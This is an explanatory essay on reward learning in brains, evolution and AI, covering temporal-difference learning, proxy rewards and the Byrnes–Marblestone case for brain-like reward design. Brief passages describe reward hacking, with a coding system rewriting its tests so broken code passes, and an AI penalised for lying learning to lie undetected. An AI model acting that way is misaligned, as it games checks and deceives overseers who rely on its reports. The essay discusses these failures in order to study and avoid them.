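# The brain as a model for artificial reward learning, and what evolution shows about specifying rewards

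## Rewards in machines, in animals and in evolution

Reward learning is learning by trial and error from signals that mark some outcomes as good and others as bad. Animals learn this way from signals their own brains produce, such as the pleasure of food or the pain of a burn. Many artificial systems learn from numbers that a program computes, and researchers call the study of these systems reinforcement learning. Hamidi and Deacon (2026) observe in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* that an engineer supplies the reward in AI research, whereas biologists ultimately trace an animal's rewards to evolution over many generations.

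Sweet taste is a simple case. Rats will work for water sweetened with saccharin, which contains no calories. In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007) let rats choose between two levers eight times a day. For nine rats, one lever gave 20 seconds of access to saccharin water and the other gave nothing. These rats had no preference on the first day but reliably chose saccharin by the seventh. For another 43 rats, the second lever delivered cocaine into a vein, and as a group they preferred saccharin from the second day on. A separate group also preferred the sugar sucrose, at a matching sweetness, to cocaine.

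The usual explanation for this appetite is that, in the past, sweetness was a good sign for an animal looking for food, because sugar carries calories and sweet things are rarely poisonous (*The Human Sweet Tooth*). Comparisons between species fit this explanation. *The Bamboo-Eating Giant Panda (Ailuropoda melanoleuca) Has a Sweet Tooth* reports that animals that regularly eat plants have working sweet receptors, while many strict carnivores have lost theirs through mutation. But Ramirez (1990), in *Why Do Sugars Taste Good?*, called the origin of the preference enigmatic, because sugars have relatively low nutritional value and animals lack specific tastes for other nutrients that they need more. Some link between sweetness and food is still the leading account, and saccharin breaks that link because it tastes sweet but provides no calories.

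### Reward, value and policy

A reward function is the rule that turns what happens to a learner into a number (sometimes several numbers) that training pushes the learner to increase. For the rat, tasting saccharin water produces a high number and an unrewarded lever press produces none. The rule is in the rat's brain rather than in the cage with the water and the lever.

A primary reward, or innate drive, is a reward or penalty that an animal has without learning it. Pain and relief from thirst are examples, and sweetness seems to be another. *Why do we like sweet taste* (Beauchamp, 2016) describes the liking for sweetness as innate, though experience after birth can shape it. In one experiment, rats had saccharin for 165 days in a row and their preference for it did not decline. If rats liked sweetness only because they had learned that it predicts calories, we would expect the preference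 to fade, since saccharin provides none.

A policy is the learner's rule for acting. Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* defines it as a function that gives the probability of each available action in every state. The rats' policy on the first day was to press the two levers about equally often, but a week later it was to press one much more often than the other.

A value function is a learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a given situation. The saccharin lever has no taste, yet seeing it comes to have value for the rat because sweet water follows. Since later rewards usually count for less, most methods multiply each one by a discount for every step of delay. With a discount of 0.9, the total that the learner tries to predict is

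next reward + 0.9 × the reward after that + 0.81 × the one after that, and so on.

Whoever or whatever sets up the learner determines the reward function. The learner has to work out the values from experience, and it can get them wrong.

### A prediction error worked by hand

The most common way to learn values is temporal-difference learning, in which the learner compares its estimates at successive moments and corrects the earlier one. The correction depends on the reward prediction error, the difference between the reward a learner gets or newly expects and what it had predicted:

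error = reward + discount × next value − current value

The learner then moves its estimate a small way in the direction of the error. With a learning rate of 0.1,

new value = current value + 0.1 × error.

Suppose a light comes on at unpredictable times and a drop of juice worth 1 always follows. For simplicity, let the discount be 1, and let the value of the time before the light stay at 0, since juice is rarely near then. The light's value also starts at 0.

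When the light comes on in the first trial, the prediction doesn't change, so the error is 0 + 0 − 0 = 0. The trial ends when the juice arrives, so the next value is 0 and the error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. The value of the light rises by a tenth of this error, to 0.1.

On the second trial, the light itself produces a small positive error. When it comes on, the learner moves from a situation worth 0 to one worth 0.1, so the error is 0 + 0.1 − 0 = 0.1. The juice is now slightly less surprising, with an error of 1 + 0 − 0.1 = 0.9, and the value of the light rises to 0.19. On further trials, the light's value keeps rising and the error at the juice keeps shrinking.

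| Trial | Value of the light before the trial | Error when the light comes on | Error when the juice arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The error has moved from the juice to the light, although the reward from the juice was 1 on every trial. If the experimenter now leaves out the juice, the error when it was due is 0 + 0 − 0.99 = −0.99, and the value of the light starts to fall. Recordings from dopamine neurons in monkeys show a broadly similar movement, which is one reason people compare brains with these algorithms.

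The shift takes longer when there is a pause between the light and the juice, because value moves back one step at a time. After the first trial, only the pause has value (0.1). On the second trial, the step from light to pause produces an error of 0.1, and the light gains a tenth of that, 0.01. On the third, the light's value rises to 0.028. A learner thus comes to value events that precede a reward by many steps, without storing the whole sequence.

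### Acting on values, and planning ahead

Actor-critic learning extends reward prediction to choosing actions. One component, the critic, learns a value function as above. Another, the actor, holds the policy. The critic's prediction error trains both, so the actor doesn't need the reward itself. Suppose the critic predicts a reward of 0.5 in a cage with two levers, and the actor happens to press the one that yields 1. The error is +0.5, so the critic raises its estimate for the cage, and the actor becomes more likely to press that lever there again. If the press yields nothing, the error is −0.5, and both change in the opposite direction.

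In model-based planning, the learner instead builds a model of its surroundings that predicts which situation and which reward will follow each action. It uses this model to try out courses of action before taking any of them, which helps when something changes. Suppose that a rat knows a maze and finds its usual corridor blocked. A learner with only stored values has to run the maze repeatedly, getting less reward than it expected, until the values of the earlier turnings have come down. A planner can add the block to its model and pick another route at once. However, planning takes more computation, and an inaccurate model can lead to bad plans. Many systems combine planning with learned values, for instance by looking a few moves ahead in chess and then estimating how good the resulting position is.

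Language models, the systems behind chatbots, first learn by imitation. They are trained on enormous amounts of text to assign a higher probability to the word that actually came next, which gives them most of their command of language. Rewards come later, when the model writes its own answers, the answers are scored, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In the terms of reinforcement learning, the model is the policy, the text so far is the state, and the next word is the action. Some scores come from human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, developers train a second network to predict which one people would pick, and that network's output serves as the reward. Other scores come from automatic checks, such as comparing the answer to a maths problem with the known solution or running tests on a piece of code.

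### Evolution as an outer loop

Natural selection acts on what rats inherit, including the circuitry that makes some things rewarding. It does not adjust a living rat's lever pressing.

Suppose two rats learn equally well and live where sweet fruit is a good source of calories. One has inherited a circuit that yields a reward of 1 for sweetness, the other a circuit that yields 0. The first learns where the fruit grows and keeps going back, while the second has no reason to. If the first leaves more young as a result, its circuit becomes more common in the next generation. Both rats inherited the reward value of sweetness and did not have to learn it during their lifetimes.

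*Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes this as two nested loops. In the inner loop an animal learns, over a lifetime, to get more of whatever its innate reward function rewards. In the outer loop mutation and selection set the reward functions of the next generation, along with other inherited things such as the brain's initial wiring. The paper counts a reward function as aligned with evolution when maximising the reward also maximises fitness, and it adapts a definition of the best reward function from earlier work by Singh. In words:

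the best reward function is the one under which learning produces the fittest behaviour.

Under this definition, the reward need not resemble fitness. A reward for sweetness can win if learning from it leads to more descendants than learning from any other reward. According to the paper, there is also no clear fixed point at which the evolution of reward functions would stop.

This picture is simplified, because evolution has no programmer and no written objective. Hamidi and Deacon warn against treating it as mere optimisation of fitness. Organisms are also shaped by genetic drift, the random change in how common a gene is, and by weaker selection on traits that no longer matter. Hamidi and Deacon quote the economist Herbert Simon's view that organisms adapt well enough to get by but do not, in general, optimise. This hardly affects the explanation of why sweetness is rewarding at all, but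 it matters a good deal to anyone who wants to infer from an animal's rewards how good a reward function can be.

Engineers have also built the outer loop in software. In *Habitats* (2026), each member of an evolving population pairs a reward function, written as a short program, with a policy trained under it. Only the reward programs vary from generation to generation. Each new program gets an untrained policy that learns by a fixed procedure, while surviving pairs keep their policies without further training.

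*Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (2025) trains a model to propose reward functions. Policies train on the proposed rewards, and their scores on a separate set of validation problems serve as the proposer's own reward. As the proposer trained, the policies' average score rose on both validation and test problems, in simulated household tasks and two collections of maths problems. The paper takes the improvement on test problems as a sign that the proposer was not simply fitting the validation problems. However, a program can tell success from failure on all these tasks, so the result is less evidence that the method would work for goals that nobody knows how to score.

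In ordinary AI development, people mostly run the outer loop. A developer trains a system, dislikes something about the result, changes the reward and trains again. Researchers disagree about whether a training run corresponds to a lifetime or to evolution, and much of the argument about what evolution implies for AI depends on the answer.

### When the reward and its purpose come apart

Biologists measure success in evolution's outer loop by inclusive fitness, which is an organism's genetic success, counting its effect on relatives' reproduction weighted by relatedness. Suppose a bird raises one fewer chick of her own to help a full sister raise three more than the sister could have raised alone. The sister's chicks count half as much as the bird's own, so the bird loses 1 and gains 1.5. Helping therefore raises her inclusive fitness, although she has fewer young of her own.

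A proxy reward is a reward for something that usually accompanies the real objective but is not the objective. Sweetness is a proxy for calories, and calories are a proxy for inclusive fitness. Engineers also use proxies, such as a reward for passing tests when the objective is code that works.

Proxies work as long as conditions stay the same. Evolutionary mismatch is harm that arises when an evolved response meets an environment unlike the one in which it was selected. For example, antifreeze contains ethylene glycol, which is sweet and poisonous, and *The Human Sweet Tooth* attributes a large proportion of accidental poisoning deaths in dogs to it. Lenoir and colleagues speculate that something similar happens with sugar in people. They argue that sweet receptors evolved where sugar was scarce, so a modern diet may produce an abnormally strong reward signal that can override self-control.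 Their experiments in rats cannot settle whether this is true.

Reward hacking means getting high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. A coding system that earns reward for passing tests might rewrite the tests so that anything passes. It would then earn high reward under the reward function as written, even though its code was broken. A rat drinking saccharin similarly gets plenty of reward but no calories, although chemists created this loophole and the rat only exploited it.

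Goal misgeneralisation is learning a goal that fits the training situations but differs from the rewarded one in new situations. Suppose a robot is rewarded for taking parcels to the loading bay, and the bay has a red door in every training building. The robot may learn to go to the loading bay or to go to the red door, since both earn the same reward. In a new building where the red door belongs to a broom cupboard, a robot that learned to go to the red door delivers its parcels to the cupboard. Correcting the reward function would not help, because it already gives no reward for that delivery. Adding a few training buildings where the loading bay has a door of another colour might prevent the error.

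### Two separate questions

People who bring brains and evolution into arguments about AI may be asking either of two questions. The first is whether engineers should copy the way the brain produces and uses reward. This depends on the finished design, including what the circuits compute, whether anyone can learn enough about them to rebuild them, and whether a machine that had them would behave as its makers hope. The second is what evolution's long record of building and altering reward functions implies about how hard it is to specify one. This concerns the search that led to the design, how often it went wrong and how far the errors could be repaired.

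Whether the brain is a good model for a learning machine is a separate question from what evolution shows about specifying rewards. Someone could believe that human kindness grows out of innate rewards worth imitating, and also that evolution's failures show how easily a slightly wrong copy of those rewards would go astray. Someone else could find evolution's record reassuring and still see no reason to model a machine on the brain. The two questions also need different evidence. Better recordings of dopamine neurons would help to decide whether the brain is a good model, but they would reveal little about how often a proxy such as sweetness leads animals into harm.

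## The case for copying the brain: learning steered by innate rewards

Steven Byrnes and Adam Marblestone make the most developed case for copying the way the brain uses reward. Byrnes is a physicist who moved into AI safety research. Marblestone worked on neuroscience at Google DeepMind and now heads Convergent Research. Both think researchers know a good deal about how a machine can learn but much less about which signals it should learn from. They think the brain is a good place to look for those signals.

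Marblestone has held a version of this view for a decade. In *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience* (2016), Marblestone, Wayne and Kording proposed that the brain trains its parts on many different cost functions. A cost function, or loss function, is like a reward function with the sign reversed, so training lowers its value. They suggested that these functions differ between brain areas, change as the animal grows up, and train circuits whose layout already suits the task.

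One of their examples is how a baby might learn to recognise hands without anyone labelling them. Shimon Ullman and colleagues built a computer model of this in 2012. A simple detector in the model picks out things that make other things move, which are mostly hands. Its detections then serve as labels for training a second detector, which learns what hands look like. Once the model recognises both hands and faces, it can learn where people are looking, on the assumption that they tend to look towards hands.

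A learner can do better than such a crude teacher because the second detector uses different cues from the first, such as the shape of the hand and its place on the body, so the two can correct each other. The combined detector ended up better than any of the rules that had trained it. Marblestone and colleagues call these rough inborn teaching signals bootstrap cost functions. They suspect that evolution favours them because a signal that teaches a skill may be much easier to specify than the finished skill.

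### Two subsystems

Byrnes has extended this idea into a model of the whole brain. In *Two subsystems* (revised January 2026), part of his online series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, he divides the brain by whether a part starts out with content. The learning subsystem makes up more than 90% of the human brain by volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Genes give it a layout and learning rules, but in Byrnes's view its connections start out random, so its outputs are useless to the animal until it learns from experience.

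The steering subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, and most of what it does is inborn. Some of its circuits raise goosebumps in the cold or control the muscle contractions of vomiting. Others send the learning subsystem rewards and other training signals. For instance, when the body is short of food, the steering subsystem produces hunger and starts rewarding the cortex for getting something to eat.

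This would explain how similar learning systems can produce very different animals. Byrnes suggests, in what he admits is an oversimplification, that a squirrel learns to bury nuts and a person learns to seek social standing largely because their brainstems reward different things. Similarly, the same learning algorithm can master chess under one reward and Go under another.

The steering subsystem also needs its own sensory processing. An expanding dark shape above a mouse is often a bird of prey, and mice apparently have a brainstem circuit that detects such shapes and makes them run. The visual cortex could not do this job because it learns from scratch. Some of its neurons may come to represent expanding dark shapes, but genes can't determine which ones, so they can't specify connections to them. The brainstem has a separate visual area, the superior colliculus, whose detectors are largely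 inborn. Byrnes argues that taste and smell are similarly processed by both a learning system and a separate, largely inborn one.

This resembles the "triune brain", a discredited theory from the 1960s and 1970s in which evolution stacked newer layers of brain on top of a reptilian one. Byrnes also rejects that theory. He thinks the earliest vertebrates, half a billion years ago, already had simple versions of both subsystems.

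Learning from scratch is more contentious. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes counts the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly among those who would probably agree with most of it. Byrnes expects strong disagreement from evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who think the mind evolved specialised modules. If they are right, genes might be able to attach rewards directly to some concepts in the cortex, and the problem Byrnes has worked hardest on would be much smaller.

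### Wanting things that no gene can name

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, described that problem on the *Dwarkesh Podcast* in November 2025. He said it is easy to see how evolution could make an animal want food that smells good, because a smell is a chemical, and genes can build a sensor for it and connect the sensor to dopamine neurons. But people also care about being in good standing with others, and there is no sensor for that. A large part of the brain has to piece together a lot of information to work it out. Sutskever felt strongly that such desires are inborn, but he knew of no good hypothesis about how evolution produced them.

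Sutskever considered and then rejected the guess that genes specify a location in the brain and attach the reward to whatever happens there. The guess was based on brain regions being in mostly the same place from person to person. But some people have had half of their brain removed in childhood, and Sutskever said they still have all the usual regions in the remaining hemisphere. This counts against fixed locations, but it doesn't rule out a process that finds the right neurons by what they do.

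In an essay for the magazine *Asterisk*, Marblestone imagines making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires and feeling ashamed. The steering subsystem presumably supplies some negative reward, but it contains no representation of a scientist. The puzzle is how an inborn motive can respond to a learned idea. Marblestone treats this as a version of what the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called the symbol grounding problem, the question of how symbols in a thinking system come to refer to things in the world.

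### From a flinch to the word "spider"

Byrnes answers that learning can find the neurons that genes cannot. Marblestone used the example of spiders to explain this idea in Patel's December 2025 interview, *AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*.

The learning starts with an inborn reaction. When a spider runs towards a child's arm, the child's superior colliculus detects something small, dark and fast coming at her body, and neurons in her hypothalamus make her flinch. The flinch comes with a negative reward. None of these circuits specifically detects spiders, and a windblown seed might also set them off.

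Elsewhere, another group of neurons is learning to predict the flinch a moment before it happens. Byrnes calls such a predictor a thought assessor and thinks it belongs to the learning subsystem. He and Marblestone variously place these predictors in the amygdala and the striatum. The predictor receives signals from many neurons in the cortex and learns by comparing its prediction with whether the child then flinches. This strengthens the connections from neurons that help it predict the flinch and weakens the rest.

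A toy version shows how this picks out the right concept. The predictor has two inputs, one active when the child sees or thinks of a spider and the other when she is in the garden. Both connections start at 0, the prediction is the sum of the active connections, and after each event every active connection changes by half the error. When a spider runs at her in the garden, the prediction is 0 and the flinch counts as 1, so both connections rise to 0.5. The next day she is in the garden and nothing happens. The prediction is 0.5 and the correct value is 0, so the garden connection falls to 0.25. After one more spider and one more quiet day, the spider connection is 0.63 and the garden connection is 0.19. Further days of both kinds bring them close to 1 and 0.

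Now her brother tells her that there is a spider on her back. Her superior colliculus has detected nothing, but she understands the word, so the neurons that represent spiders become active in her cortex. The predictor responds by sending a strong signal to the steering subsystem. This can trigger much the same inborn response as a real spider would, even though her genes could not have specified the word in advance.

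Byrnes argues in *Reward Function Design* that ordinary value learning is not enough to explain this. A child who has learned to dislike spiders will at first dislike signs of them too. But if the only penalty comes from the inborn detector, a spider that she knows about but cannot see brings no penalty, and with experience her value function will learn the difference between spiders in view and spiders out of view. She could then avoid the penalty by closing her eyes. In Byrnes's model, the predictor feeds into the reward function itself, so the thought of a spider nearby brings a real penalty and she keeps avoiding the spider.

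The predictor could in principle unlearn its response too, because people often mention spiders when none is about to run at anyone. But if the steering subsystem acts on the prediction, the word causes a real flinch and the prediction comes true. This loop could sustain a learned fear. It would also need some way of weakening, since people do get over groundless fears, but the spider example doesn't explain how that happens.

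The same process could attach inborn social reactions to learned ideas about people. Laughter is one of the cases Byrnes has worked out in most detail. He thinks that circuits in the hypothalamus trigger laughter when an animal senses mild signs of danger but is otherwise safe, as when someone tickles a baby. Marblestone reports that researchers have found such circuits in tickled rats. A predictor of laughter could then learn to recognize the same mixture of threat and safety in more abstract situations, until a joke at a dinner party is enough to trigger laughter. There may be hundreds or thousands of these predictors, for reactions such as goosebumps and crying and for sensations such as the taste of salt. Byrnes has also proposed specific circuits for sympathy and the wish for approval.

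Some animal evidence fits parts of the model. A young songbird memorises an older bird's song and practises until its own matches. Its dopamine neurons respond according to whether a note came closer to the memorised song or further from it. These error signals are suppressed when the bird sings to a mate. So a reward signal can depend on something the animal has learned. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of a learning centre called the mushroom body. So even a small brain can have many separate teaching signals. Neither finding shows that a predictor links the concept of a respected colleague to shame in people. Marblestone describes the theory as "far from validated in its details".

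### The argument from learning with little data

The first argument for copying the brain is that it might make AI more capable. People learn a great deal from much less data than language models need, and Marblestone suspects that the brain's loss functions are a large part of the reason. He divides a learning system into its architecture, learning rule and training signals, and thinks AI researchers have largely mastered the first two but still rely on simple training signals, such as how accurately a model predicts the next word. Evolution may have built many signals for different brain areas and switched them on at different ages, giving each area its own curriculum.

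Such a curriculum could reduce the data needed for learning. An animal rewarded only for surviving or reproducing would get the reward far too late to learn from it. Rewards for play and exploration come early and often, and they build skills that matter later. Similarly, a baby whose brainstem directs its attention to faces and voices soon gets good examples to learn from about where people are looking. Following its parent's gaze helps the baby attend to the same thing, which makes it easier to learn by imitation. The signals could also be few enough to fit in a genome, since each one only has to start a process that learning then completes.

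Ullman's model shows that a crude inborn signal can replace labels for at least one visual skill. There is much less evidence that such signals explain the speed of human learning as a whole. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes writes that a person can learn to drive with minimal instruction and a week of practice, whereas teaching an AI took dozens of experts, 15 years and $5 billion. Commenters replied that a new driver already has many years of seeing, moving and watching other people drive, and that engineers have spent a century adapting cars and roads to human abilities. One concluded that better reward functions were probably not the main cause of the gap between people and AI.

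This objection is good against the example but weaker against Marblestone, because his staged signals would guide learning during the years before the driving lessons. The comparison with driving can't separate the effect of those signals from the effect of the amount of experience. A better test would train the same network on the same experience with and without staged signals, and measure how much data each version needed.

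Marblestone calls the idea a "personal hunch" and discusses several alternatives. The cortex might be able to predict any part of its input from any other part, while a language model is trained only to predict what comes next. Evolution might also have built useful assumptions into the brain's architecture, for example that objects have surfaces and can hide one another. When Patel asked whether the real difference might be how AI systems represent sound, images and text, Marblestone agreed it was possible and said nobody could yet untangle these questions.

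The recent history of AI also gives some reason for doubt. DeepMind's Atari-playing system of 2013 drew on ideas about dopamine and about how the brain replays memories. By around 2020, however, many researchers had accepted the computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson" that general methods with a lot of computing power beat carefully designed details, including those taken from the brain. A long list of specialised rewards looks like the kind of detail Sutton had in mind. Marblestone accepts this history in his essay, but replies that researchers have hardly explored training signals, so they may still have something to learn from the brain there.

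### The argument from safety

The second argument holds whether or not innate rewards make learning faster. Byrnes expects developers to move eventually from language models to systems that learn continually from reward and plan with a model of the world, as he thinks the brain does. He calls such a system brain-like AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning an AI that can do the full range of intelligent work that people do). Its source code would have a place for the reward function, and somebody would have to decide what to put there.

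Byrnes sorts the possible contents of that slot into three groups.

| Kind of innate drive | Examples | Do people have it? | Would developers include it by default? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed for general intelligence | Curiosity; perhaps attention to people and language | Yes | Yes |
| Other human drives | Those behind love, guilt and fairness; hunger; fear of spiders | Usually | No |
| Drives unlike those of any animal | Increasing a company's bank balance; inventing a better solar cell | No | Yes |

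Byrnes does not count compassion among the drives that intelligence requires, because high-functioning sociopaths seem to lack some of the usual social instincts and yet understand the world well. A developer would soon discover that an AI without curiosity learns badly, but an AI without compassion might not have this problem. The two arguments therefore favour copying somewhat different parts of the brain. Someone who cared only about capability could copy curiosity and an interest in human speech, add a drive to make money, and stop there. Byrnes regards something like this as the default outcome and considers it dangerous.

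Writing a safe reward function from scratch is hard. A penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught, because the reward function cannot respond to a lie that nobody detects, so the AI may learn to lie more carefully. Byrnes argues that almost every reward function in the research literature has this weakness, because it depends only on outward behaviour and its results. On his model, the human reward function also depends on what a person is thinking, through the thought assessors, which would explain why people can feel ashamed of a lie that nobody has discovered.

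Byrnes takes the human reward function as proof that a reward function can produce an agent that is not ruthless, because it leads to compassion and respect for norms, at least sometimes. This proof covers only people, who live among others of roughly equal power, and even among them there are exceptions. Marblestone concedes that a perfect understanding of how the brain steers itself might not carry over to steering an artificial superintelligence.

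Byrnes complains that hardly anyone works on designing reward functions. A 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably spend a few paragraphs on what the function should be and the rest on how to maximise it. He sees the same imbalance in the part of neuroscience closest to AI, where researchers study how the cortex and basal ganglia learn from reward and mostly ignore the hypothalamus and brainstem, which produce it. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* calls for a field that would study how the human reward function leads to compassion and look for new kinds of reward function for machines. One commenter argued that work on language models needs such a field too, because developers already write long descriptions of good conduct and have another model turn them into rewards.

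Byrnes treats language models as a separate case because most of their abilities come from imitating human text. The safety argument therefore depends on his forecast that brain-like AGI will be developed. Marblestone accepts that if large language models turn out to be enough for general intelligence, Byrnes's model of the brain would have little to contribute to AI safety. Byrnes puts superintelligent brain-like AGI between 5 and 25 years away, but says it could come sooner or later than that.

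### What they would copy

Neither Byrnes nor Marblestone wants to give machines the full set of human drives, which on Byrnes's list includes jealousy and the pursuit of status. Byrnes calls the human reward function a possible "jumping-off point". Marblestone would imitate the brain's methods of teaching itself without copying the brain exactly. He suggests comparing the steering circuits of related species with different social instincts to find out which signals make an animal friendly.

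In *Two paths forward*, another part of his series, Byrnes considers both adapting human social instincts and a second route, which he calls "controlled AGI". He rejects the idea that raising an AGI in a loving human family would be enough. On his model, an upbringing supplies experience, and a child who responds to it with affection does so partly because of innate drives.

Both acknowledge that much of this is guesswork. Byrnes has spent years on the circuits behind human social instincts, and he says his hypotheses need much more experimental data, especially maps of how neurons connect. Marblestone describes these hypotheses as incomplete, both as biology and as algorithms. He compares testing them without a better map of the brain to a fishing expedition, and thinks useful results would take large mapping projects and probably more than a few years. His own argument also rests on an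 unsettled assumption. In 2016, he and his colleagues wrote that it was "far from established" which brain processes come from optimising cost functions and which come from genetics or self-organising circuits.

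## The case against copying the brain

The best-known reason to doubt Byrnes and Marblestone comes from the history of AI. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods work best in the long run if they can use more computing power. Researchers usually work as though their computing power will stay the same, so they build human knowledge of the problem into their methods. This helps at first, but computing keeps getting cheaper, and eventually a simpler method that does more computation overtakes theirs.

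The program that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on searching enormous numbers of possible moves. Most computer-chess researchers had tried to use human understanding of the game, and they complained that brute force was not how people played chess. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat those that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Early vision programs searched for edges or cylinders, but modern neural networks have little built in beyond convolution, which applies the same small detector at every position in an image.

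These examples count against building in conclusions about the world. They count less clearly against copying a way of learning, because Sutton wants agents that "can discover like we can" and objects only to building in what people have already discovered. Innate rewards fall somewhere between the two. An inborn detector for small, dark, fast things is knowledge about the world, so Sutton would presumably leave it out, but curiosity is much more general. Search and learning also need a goal, since a chess program can't learn that it is supposed to win just by examining positions. Sutton's lesson therefore challenges Marblestone's hope that inborn signals will make AI learn faster, but it has little bearing on which goals a machine should have.

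*From CAPTCHA to Commonsense* (2020) uses the "no free lunch" theorem to defend the brain as a model. Under this theorem, no single algorithm can be efficient at every problem. A learner that needs little data relies on assumptions about its surroundings, and the brain evidently makes good ones. However, the theorem doesn't show that the brain's assumptions are the best ones for a machine, or that people have to build them in by hand.

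### What AI has taken from the brain

AI researchers have borrowed from the study of brains and behaviour several times, but usually only a rough idea. The oldest case is the artificial neural network. In 1943, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the neuron as a logic device that is either on or off. Engineers found their framework useful, although the science historian Matthew Cobb, in Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025), calls it "complete rubbish" as an account of the nervous system. The psychologist Donald Hebb then proposed that connections in the brain strengthen with use. His idea inspired Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1958, which learned by adjusting the weights of its connections depending on whether its predictions were right.

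Neural networks still learn by adjusting weights, an idea borrowed from the brain. But training networks with many layers also required backpropagation, which calculates how to change each weight to reduce the error. According to Quanta Magazine, backpropagation did not come directly from neuroscience.

Convolution has a clearer biological source. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel probed the visual cortex of cats and found layers of neurons that respond to increasingly complex details. Convolutional networks use a simplified version of this arrangement, starting with edges and building up to ears or faces. An engineer might have reached the same design without this research, since an ear looks much the same wherever it is in a photograph. Convolution is one of the few built-in assumptions that Sutton found still in use in computer vision.

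Temporal-difference learning owes more to psychology. It mainly borrowed the idea that animals learn when an outcome differs from what they expected. Animal-learning theory probably mattered a good deal to the method's development, because it supplied the problem as well as part of the solution, but nobody needed to know which cells did the computation. Sutton published the method in 1988, and it led to a backgammon program that played better than people. *Integrating Model Development Across Computational Neuroscience, Cognitive Science and Machine Learning* (2023) recounts how reinforcement learning then transformed neuroscientists' understanding of dopamine.

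The brain's replay of memories was one inspiration for DeepMind's Atari-playing system, which stored past moments of play and trained on them again. Replay also has an ordinary engineering justification, because successive frames of a game are nearly identical and a network learns better from a random mix of old and new ones.

Large language models owe much less to recent neuroscience. Gros (2025), in *From generative AI to the brain*, attributes the progress of generative AI to clearly defined principles and suggests that neuroscientists investigate whether the brain uses them too. *Brain-AI convergence* (2026) lists parallels between the neocortex and transformers, the type of network behind most language models. It proposes, but does not demonstrate, that closer imitation may make AI more efficient. If engineers arrived at brain-like methods without studying the brain, the parallels could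 equally be a reason not to copy it.

None of these borrowed ideas was an innate drive, except possibly curiosity, which researchers have used to make agents explore. Loosely imitating how brains learn has sometimes worked, but hardly anyone has tested what happens when a machine has an animal's rewards.

### One simple reward in a complicated world

Marblestone suspects that the brain depends on many specialised training signals. In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh and colleagues at DeepMind, including Sutton, took nearly the opposite view. They proposed that perception, language, social intelligence and other abilities arise because they help an agent get more reward, so researchers do not need a separate objective for each.

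A squirrel that is only trying to reduce its hunger still has to recognise good nuts, handle them, choose where to bury them, remember the places and mislead thieves. Even an odd reward might require many abilities. An agent that gets +1 for each round pebble it collects would first have to learn what a round pebble looks like. To collect more, it might have to find the right beaches and understand the tides, and eventually it might persuade people to help, invent machinery or set up a company. On this view, the difficulty comes from the world, so many different rewards would lead agents to develop similar abilities.

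Silver and colleagues' leading example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program whose reward is 0 until the end of a game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. With no other goal, it learned the openings, tactics and endgames of Go, which earlier researchers had treated as separate problems. The same method worked for chess. They admit that such games are far narrower than the natural world, and they offer no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need.

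Experience with another game suggests that learning from a simple reward can be much slower. *The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained a team of agents to play Dota, a complex video game, using a reward that combined many signals from the game. Dota experts had chosen and weighted these signals. When the researchers tried rewarding only wins and penalising only losses, the agents still learned, but training was about ten times slower and levelled off for a while in the middle. Marblestone would expect the detailed reward to speed up learning, but its details came from Dota experts rather than from the brain.

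Animals are not a clear example of learning from a single simple reward. Silver and colleagues suggest that selection for fitness may explain how a baby's brain starts out, and that the child then learns from an intrinsic reward that serves fitness. This is close to Byrnes's view, in which the intrinsic reward has many parts. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2022) disputes the claim that a single-number reward is sufficient.

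The pebble collector also illustrates a safety problem. It would persuade people to help because helpers bring pebbles, but once it had better machinery, it would have no reason to look after them. If many different rewards lead to intelligence, an intelligent agent may have almost any goal, so a developer who wants it to care about people still has to choose a reward that makes it do so.

### Rewards from the consequences of actions

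Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, develop the idea into a plan for future AI. They object that in much current training, a person judges an answer before anyone has tried it, as an expert might judge a cake recipe by reading it. They would rather have someone bake the cake, eat it and report whether it was tasty. They call this kind of reward grounded, because it measures the consequences of the agent's actions. An agent that learns only from experts' judgements can't discover a strategy that the experts undervalue.

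The world offers many grounded signals, such as heart rate, exam results, sales and the strength of a new material. Silver and Sutton recognise that a single signal would not let users steer a general-purpose system. They therefore suggest using a neural network as the reward function, with what the user wants and what happens in the world as its inputs. For someone trying to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. If the user is unhappy with the results, their feedback changes the combination.

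Silver and Sutton argue that people could often correct a bad reward function this way. For example, if a system set to make paperclips began to cause concern, its reward would change before the system used up the Earth's resources. They also say this doesn't guarantee perfect alignment, and that people would have fewer chances to intervene when agents act alone for long periods.

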